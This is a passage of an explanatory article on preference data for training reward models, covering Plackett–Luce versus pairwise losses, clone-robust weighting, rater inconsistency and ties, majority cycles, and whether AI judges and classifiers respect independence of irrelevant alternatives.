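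Dropping IIA can't explain most of the advantage that Tang and Feng's smoothed Mallows loss has over plain DPO. Most of that advantage appeared with a single pair per prompt, where both losses used the same data, and IIA only restricts how choices from different sets relate to each other. The losses also differ in that DPO responds most strongly to pairs that the model gets badly wrong, while the smoothed Mallows loss responds most strongly to pairs with similar rewards. The Mallows loss also gives more weight to prompts on which the model's next words are more predictable.

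The Mallows model would not correct the winner-only error either. If one GPT-3.5 answer wins 30% of the time against three fixed GPT-4 answers that each win 23.3% of the time, the most probable underlying order puts the GPT-3.5 answer first.

The results also depend on the judge. When GPT-5-mini judged the Arena-Hard answers, plain DPO scored 25.9%, the Mallows loss with top-two rankings 25.8% and the Plackett–Luce loss 24.9%. On Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, the Mallows loss beat DPO by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval but trailed it by 2.4 points after the adjustment for length.

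Even a clean comparison on these data would provide little evidence about violations of IIA. The rankings come from a reward model that gives each response a fixed score and sorts by it, so adding a near-duplicate can't change how any other two responses compare. Human raters who disagree with each other can produce rankings that violate IIA.

### Robot rewards from ranked images

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, made a closer comparison on a different problem. They trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. During training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked images of the scene by how near the task was to completion. They trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the robot.

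For rankings of three, four and five images, Katkuri and colleagues trained one reward model with the Plackett–Luce loss and another on all the pairs in each ranking. They also trained a reward model on single pairs. Each run used 728 rankings, four in each of 182 rounds. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

| Images per ranking | Loss | Drawer | Door | Button |
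|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pairwise | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| 3 | Pairwise, all pairs | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| 3 | Plackett–Luce | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| 4 | Pairwise, all pairs | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| 4 | Plackett–Luce | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| 5 | Pairwise, all pairs | 89 | 47 | 7 |
| 5 | Plackett–Luce | 81 | 54 | 26 |

For a given number of images, both losses used the same number and kind of rankings, but the rankings themselves differed because each robot's behaviour determined which images it produced. The pairwise loss did better in six of the nine comparisons and averaged 54%, against 52% for the other loss.

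Katkuri and colleagues emphasise the button task with five images, where Plackett–Luce led by 19 points with a p-value of 0.045. But nine independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 37% of the time even if the losses were equally good. After correction for the nine tests, the p-value is 0.405.

The experiment could have missed large differences. On the door task with five images, a difference of seven points had a p-value of 0.83, which implies that the gap would have had to exceed 80 points to reach significance. Results also varied widely between runs. In a version of the drawer task with only one ranking of three images per round, the five runs trained on all pairs ended with success rates of 0%, 95%, 100%, 0% and 80%.

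The same table also shows the effect of extra information when the loss is held fixed. A ranking of five images supplies ten pairs for one request to GPT-5.6 Luna, while a single comparison supplies one. With the pairwise loss, using rankings instead of single comparisons left success at 89% on the drawer task, raised it from 39% to 47% on the door task and lowered it from 38% to 7% on the button task. Longer rankings may have been harder for the AI rater to get right, but the pattern could also be due to chance because each condition had five runs.

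Lee and colleagues, whose algorithm chooses which responses to show, found that the pairwise loss worked better in practice. Tang and Feng found the opposite, and the robot experiment showed no clear difference. So there is no good evidence yet that either loss is generally better for training. Details such as how a program groups the pairs may matter more.

### Giving near-duplicates less weight

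Near-duplicate responses can also distort rewards learned from pairwise comparisons. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove this for the standard pairwise method and propose a correction. Like the Borda count, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate when they are compared equally often, so the number of copies of each opponent can change the ranking.

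Suppose raters rank three descriptions of Paris, about romance, art and food. Sixty percent rank them in the order romance, art, food; 15% art, food, romance; and 25% food, art, romance. Romance gets 60% of the votes against each of the others. Art gets 40% against romance and 75% against food, an average of 57.5%, so romance has the higher reward. Adding a second, nearly identical description of food leaves romance's average at 60% but raises art's to (40 + 75 + 75)/3 = 63%, so art gets the higher reward.

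This can't happen if all raters follow one Bradley–Terry model and the data are plentiful, because the stronger response then has the higher average win rate against any collection of opponents. The raters in the example don't follow a single model. Their odds are 1.5 for romance against art and 3 for art against food, so a single model would give odds of 4.5 for romance against food, but the actual odds are 1.5.

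Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by how distinctive it is. They represent responses as points in a space where similar texts are close together. Each response's weight is the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other response, and a comparison's weight is the product of its two responses' weights. If the three descriptions of Paris start with a weight of 1/3 each and the two about food then share theirs, food counts as much as before and romance still ranks first.

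A near-duplicate can still shift the weights a little. In one example from Procaccia and colleagues, three responses sit at corners of a square, and one has a weight of 0.375. Adding a response close to it reduces its weight to 0.025 and gives the new one 0.395, for a total of 0.42. As the two points get closer, the total falls back toward 0.375. Procaccia and colleagues also prove that the rewards change arbitrarily little if the new response is close enough to an old one. The proof assumes that the data give the true preference rate for every pair and that each rater values similar responses similarly.

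They tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which also simulated three types of rater with different interests in food, art and romance. They compared the original dataset with one that had extra near-duplicate descriptions. With the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but art did in the one with near-duplicates. With the weighted loss, each topic's average reward was roughly the same in both datasets.

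The experiment covers one prompt, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common near-duplicates are in practice. They also doubt that ordinary answers to this prompt would fall into such distinct groups. Using the weights also requires choosing how to measure similarity and which texts count as possible responses. An unusual response could get a large weight only because no other response is similar to it.

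Stable rewards can still be incorrect. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average of raters' rewards from pairwise preference rates, even with unlimited data. Suppose two raters answer equally often, and 70% of their answers favour one response over another. Both raters might have a reward difference of 0.85, or one might have a difference of 9.2 and choose the first response almost every time while the other has a difference of −0.4 and chooses it 40% of the time. The average difference is 0.85 in the first case and 4.4 in the second, but the analyst sees the same 70% in both.

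The weights would not fix the experiment with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers if the developer broke the winner-only answers into pairs. Each comparison has the same weight whichever response wins, so the odds between the two kinds of answer would stay at 9 to 7. The developer would have to put the weights inside the choice formula instead, for example by multiplying the strength of each GPT-4 answer by 1/3. The three together would then count as one answer, and the fitted ratio would be the correct 7 to 3. This requires knowing which answers raters see as near-duplicates, and similar wording is only a rough guide.

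## How far human and AI raters depart from the model

A direct test of IIA on reward-model data would copy the decoy experiments. Half the raters would see responses A and B alone, and the other half would see them with a third response. If raters ranked every response they saw, the experiment could test two conditions. Under IIA, the odds of A against B among first places are the same in both groups. Under any random utility model with fixed utilities, the share of raters who place A above B is the same in both groups. An analyst would need about 1,560 judgments per group for an 80% chance of detecting a change in that share from 50% to 55%.

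No study of this kind seems to have been published for human raters of language-model responses, and existing datasets are a poor substitute. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the available datasets typically record a prompt, two responses and a label. Because raters always choose between two responses, an analyst can test only whether the odds of choosing A over B, multiplied by the odds of choosing B over C, equal the odds of choosing A over C. This test needs many raters per pair. Where raters rank longer lists, as they did for InstructGPT, two responses normally appear together in only one list, so an analyst can't check whether the odds between them change when the rest of the list does.

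Researchers have measured how often raters agree with themselves and with each other, and how often they see no difference between options. These results mostly concern the model's other assumptions.

### Repeated answers

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. Only one response in each pair drew on stored facts about the person. Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before in 51 (68%).

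If a rater picks one response with probability p each time, and her two answers are independent, she agrees with herself with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 68% when p is 0.8. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, so the 68% is probably an average over some pairs where raters almost always repeat their choice and others where they choose almost at random. Switching to "about the same" also counted as disagreement, so some of the 24 changes may not have been reversals.

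When a rater answers the same question differently the second time, that is not evidence against IIA, because a random utility model allows each person to draw new utilities at every question. But if people often change their answers, two people can disagree without having different tastes.

Strong preferences seemed more stable than weak ones. Raters who had called a response "much better" chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) for "slightly better". The researchers therefore trained and tested their model only on the "much better" answers, which left 291 of 821 judgments. But the gap between 74% and 59% is only about 1.4 standard errors, even if we treat the ten people's answers as independent. Discarding weak preferences can also exaggerate the differences between responses, just as discarding ties can.

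In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when somebody changes their answers. Fifty online participants each made 20 choices between two AI responses and explained each choice on a separate page. In four trials per participant, that page showed the response they had rejected as their choice. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials.

This doesn't mean the original choices were arbitrary. The page showed only one response and no label, so a participant might have forgotten which text she had picked. Some explanations also drew on the original response even though the participant hadn't reported a swap. A more useful figure for reward modelling is the participants' rate of agreement with the existing labels, which was only 56%, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. The labels came from the Anthropic dialogue dataset that Rafailov and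 colleagues used to test DPO. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the dataset's raters 63% of the time.

Random errors in the labels move every pairwise preference rate towards one half but not past it, so with enough data they shrink the differences in reward but keep the order. Wu reversed labels at random and found that the average reward difference halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for a small model and 33% for a larger one. The small model's accuracy on pairs stayed above 61% until more than 30% of labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward differences did far more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest. Careless raters would do less damage than reversing every close pair, because people who guess on close pairs get about half of them right.

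### Near-ties that raters have to order

Raters often report ties when given the option. In an experiment for *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters marked two answers as equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons, or 41%. In the study of ChatGPT users, the share was 18%, even though the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences.

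*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) separates disagreements over ties from opposite preferences. When people compared research ideas, two raters gave the same answer only 44% of the time (confidence interval 30% to 58%), but they preferred opposite ideas only 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, one rater saw a tie and the other did not.

If the same people had been unable to declare a tie and had guessed instead, they would have contradicted each other in at least a third of cases instead of a tenth. A guess contradicts the other rater's preference half the time, which adds 23 percentage points. Low agreement in data without ties can therefore come from indifference as well as from opposed tastes.

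Random guesses on ties do little harm to the estimates. For the earlier rater, A is three times as strong as B, and she sees a tie whenever her noisy utilities differ by less than 0.5. If she guesses at random when she sees a tie, the odds of A against B are 2.8, close to the correct 3. If she instead picks the response shown first, and the developer always shows B first, the odds drop to 1.8. Showing the responses in random order brings the odds back to 2.8.

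Habits like this are a bigger problem in long lists. A list of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and if 41% of them were near-ties, the rater would have no real opinion on about 15. If she leaves those responses in the order they appeared, the same habit determines all 15 comparisons, so they are far from independent.

### Display order, list length and lower ranks

Position can strongly affect choices when the options are alike. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. A model with one strength per item predicts equal shares, because identical pairs have the same strength.

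It is unclear how strongly display order affects people who rank AI responses. Nobody seems to have published measurements of whether their rankings get noisier as lists get longer, or whether they take less care over the lower ranks. Plackett–Luce assumes that they take equal care at every rank.

Careless ordering of the lower places can make full breaking underestimate the differences in strength between responses. Suppose responses a, b and c have strengths 3, 2 and 1, and raters choose the best one carefully but order the other two at random. Response a then ranks above c in two thirds of the rankings, so full breaking gives odds of 2 for a over c instead of the correct 3. Comparing only the first-place response with the others gives the correct odds, and comparing the second-place response with the third gives odds of 1.

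A developer could check for this in existing rankings. Under Plackett–Luce, the comparisons from each position lead to the same strengths, so she could fit one reward model to first-place comparisons and another to second-place comparisons and see whether the results match. A mismatch wouldn't identify the cause, because near-duplicates and groups with different tastes also cause mismatches.

How closely people follow a model depends partly on what the developer asks them to do. Hatgis-Kessell and Knox (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of bringing people's answers closer to an assumed model: showing them the quantities the model uses, training them to follow it, and rewording the question. Each had a significant effect for at least one model. The models describe how people judge behaviour in tasks with many steps, so the results leave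 open whether similar training would bring raters closer to satisfying IIA.

### Raters with different tastes

Fitting one strength per response assumes that all raters' answers come from the same set of strengths. This assumption seems to hold better for some tasks than for others. In *TaP* (2025), people judged pairs of responses to 300 prompts, with ties allowed, and agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time.

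Agreement was lower in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), in which three raters judged each of 400 pairs of responses to people with dementia. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.52. If the three possible answers were equally common, two raters would have agreed about 68% of the time. For one close comparison between two systems, kappa fell to 0.43, and the raters' written explanations showed different priorities.

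Raters can also split into groups with different preferences. For *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025), five members of a research group ranked the output of eight image models on 200 samples. The three graduate students agreed closely, while the two undergraduates had notably different preferences. Five raters are too few to show why they split, but independent noise around one set of strengths would not normally produce such a split over 200 samples.

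Pairwise training gives each response a single reward even when raters' tastes differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that these rewards rank the responses by Borda count, for the same reason as in the earlier example of people ranking colours. The result assumes that data is plentiful, every pair is compared equally often, and the reward model is flexible enough to give each response any reward.

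Suppose raters rank four answers about whether a town should build a new road: one argues for it ("for"), one argues against it ("against"), one sets out both sides well ("balanced"), and one sets out both sides vaguely ("vague"). The 55% of raters who support the road rank the answers, from best to worst, "for", "balanced", "vague", "against". The other 45% rank them "against", "balanced", "vague", "for".

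| Answer | Share of raters who rank it first | Average share of pairwise votes | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the road | 55% | 55% | 0.16 |
| Balanced | 0% | 67% | 0.53 |
| Vague | 0% | 33% | −0.53 |
| Against the road | 45% | 45% | −0.16 |

The fitted model gives the balanced answer the highest reward, although no rater ranks it first. The model predicts that 59% of raters would choose the balanced answer over the answer in favour of the road, but 45% do.

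This result depends on the vague answer, which loses to the balanced one in every ranking and so raises the balanced answer's average. Without the vague answer, the balanced one gets 50% of the pairwise votes and the answer in favour gets 55%, so their order reverses. A developer might welcome the original result, since the balanced answer is everybody's second choice, but whether the trained model takes a side would depend on whether the initial model happened to write a poor answer.

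### Majority cycles

In the road example, a different set of rewards could at least agree with every majority. The majorities rank the answers in the order "for", "balanced", "vague", "against", so any rewards that decrease in that order would work. Sometimes no such order exists. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example, which is due to Condorcet. A third of raters rank three responses y1, y2, y3, another third rank them y2, y3, y1, and the rest rank them y3, y1, y2.

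Two thirds of raters prefer y1 to y2, two thirds prefer y2 to y3, and two thirds prefer y3 to y1. To agree with all three majorities, a reward model would have to score y1 above y2, y2 above y3, and y3 above y1, which is impossible because rewards are numbers. A Bradley–Terry fit gives y1, y2 and y3 the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair.

This population also violates IIA. When all three responses are available, each is the favourite of a third of raters, so the odds of choosing y1 over y2 are 1. When only y1 and y2 are available, the odds are 2.

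Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no exact ties, a single score can agree with every majority if and only if there is no cycle. The absence of a cycle is enough because we can start with any response, move to one that beats it by majority, and keep going. The path never returns to an earlier response, so it must end at one that nothing beats. We give that response the highest score, set it aside, and repeat with the others.

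Liu and colleagues randomly drew the share of a population holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. This is only a rough guide, since real populations may not resemble random ones. Liu and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of raters (at least three), the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

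If three raters each order three responses at random, their majorities form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or 5.6%. Twenty responses contain 1,140 groups of three, so three raters ordering all twenty at random would produce about 63 such cycles on average.

The theorem is less damaging to reward models than it sounds, because it assumes that each rater draws a ranking from the Plackett–Luce formula, with strengths in a fixed range. In a large enough population of such raters, majorities follow the order of the strengths, so no cycle remains unless some strengths are equal. The theorem's cycles can arise merely from chance variation in a small panel's votes, and a reward model should smooth them out. The cycle in Condorcet's example, however, remains no matter how many raters the developer hires.

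Another approach models the preference rate for each pair directly. Liu and colleagues study Nash learning from human feedback, in which the developer looks for a language model whose responses win at least half the time on average against those of any other model. With Condorcet's three responses, this model generates each a third of the time. If one response beats every other by majority, the model always generates it, as a maximal lottery would. In the road example, it would therefore always generate the argument for the road, and 45% of raters would get the answer they liked least.

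### AI models that judge responses

Researchers can show an AI rater the same two responses in different sets as often as they like. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using two versions of Meta's Llama 3 and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They had each model rank responses A, B and C, then A, B and D, and counted how often its order of A and B reversed.

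| Judge | Third response listed last | Third response listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 7.1% | 13.5% |

They interpret the reversals as violations of IIA, but a judge that satisfies IIA can also reverse its order by chance. A judge that followed Plackett–Luce and ranked A above B 94% of the time would reverse in about 11% of such tests. To rule out chance, the researchers would need to know how often the judge reverses its order when it ranks the same three responses twice, which they don't report. The effect of position is harder to attribute to chance, since both judges reversed more often when the third response came first.

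Display order also affects newer judges. *Distill, Debate, Discover* reversed the order of two research ideas and found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave consistent judgments of their significance and clarity only 72% to 76% of the time.

AI judges may also treat near-ties differently than people do. Tripathi and colleagues tested four models on pairs of responses that followed their instructions equally well. When the models scored each response separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs, but when they compared the responses directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7%. For the research ideas, two AI judges gave exactly the same answer 82% of the time, nearly twice the rate for two people. A single set of strengths may therefore fit a panel of AI judges better than it fits the people the panel replaces.

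### AI models that choose among other options

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tests IIA more carefully, using a model that classifies texts instead of judging responses. Jev, the commercial model it studies, takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and called Jev 299,463 times. In a typical task, Jev classified what a bank customer was asking about.

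For each text, the researchers measured the odds of the correct label against the most plausible wrong one, first with only those two options and then with a third option added. Jev's answers vary for the same input, so they repeated the calls and subtracted the variation expected by chance. The Llama test lacked this baseline. They also averaged over the order of the two original labels and measured shifts in the odds only on texts where both labels had a probability of at least 5%.

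In the two main datasets, every kind of added option changed the odds, typically multiplying or dividing them by 1.2 to 1.7 (a shift of 0.20 to 0.52 in the log-odds). Even a news topic unrelated to the text, which got at most 0.1% of the probability, shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23. Adding unrelated options until the list had 255 raised the typical shift to about 1.

Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label lowered the correct label's average probability only slightly, from 65.6% to 64.0%. Under IIA, a paraphrase as strong as the original would have lowered it to about 49%. Jev thus treats near-duplicates much as the commuters treat red and blue buses, although the paraphrase took only about a third of the two wrong labels' combined probability instead of half. A label that only resembled the wrong label also took probability mainly from that label, as in the similarity effect. There was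 no sign of an attraction effect.

Rajput and colleagues ran the same test on Kev-4B, which scores each option separately, as a reward model does. Its odds typically shifted by only 0.01 to 0.03. But on texts where the choice was difficult, going from two options to 255, most of them unrelated to the task, lowered its accuracy from 75% to 58%, while Jev's fell from 73% to 63%. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option also made its odds stable, but lowered its accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. So comparing the options with each other violates IIA but can lead to better answers.

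In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested 12 language models as investors. Each model chose between two portfolios, described by their expected return and risk, and then again after the researchers added a third with a lower expected return and higher risk than either. They scored each model from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other stayed the same. Scores ranged from 0.12 (a 15-fold change in the odds) for Google's Gemma 4 to 0.92 (a change of about 17%) for the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models.

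Their results don't quite support calling IIA the weakest of the six axioms they tested. Eleven of the 12 models scored lower on reflexivity, which requires a model to split its choices evenly between two identical portfolios. Most models strongly favoured one position in the list. The IIA test is also stricter than some of the others, which makes the comparison uneven. Any change in the odds lowers a model's IIA score, whereas a model passes the transitivity test if its preferences point in the right directions, however much their strength varies.

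The scale also penalises models with strong preferences. The same increase in expected return shifts Gemma 4's log-odds 38 times as much as the smaller Llama's, so a disturbance equivalent to the same return would lower Gemma's score much more. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the added portfolio mostly changes how strongly a model prefers one option, and affects which one it prefers only when the two are nearly equal in value.

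These results matter directly to developers who use AI models to rank responses, though only the Llama test involved that task. Labels and portfolios are much shorter than responses, and a classification task has a correct answer. None of the three studies measures how people rank responses. A language model that reads a whole list in one prompt can be sensitive to position and wording in ways that people are not, and the GPT-4 raters in Xu and colleagues' experiment were simulating tastes the researchers gave them. People show attraction effects in some settings, while Jev showed none. Rajput and colleagues leave to future work a comparison with people on the same sets of options.
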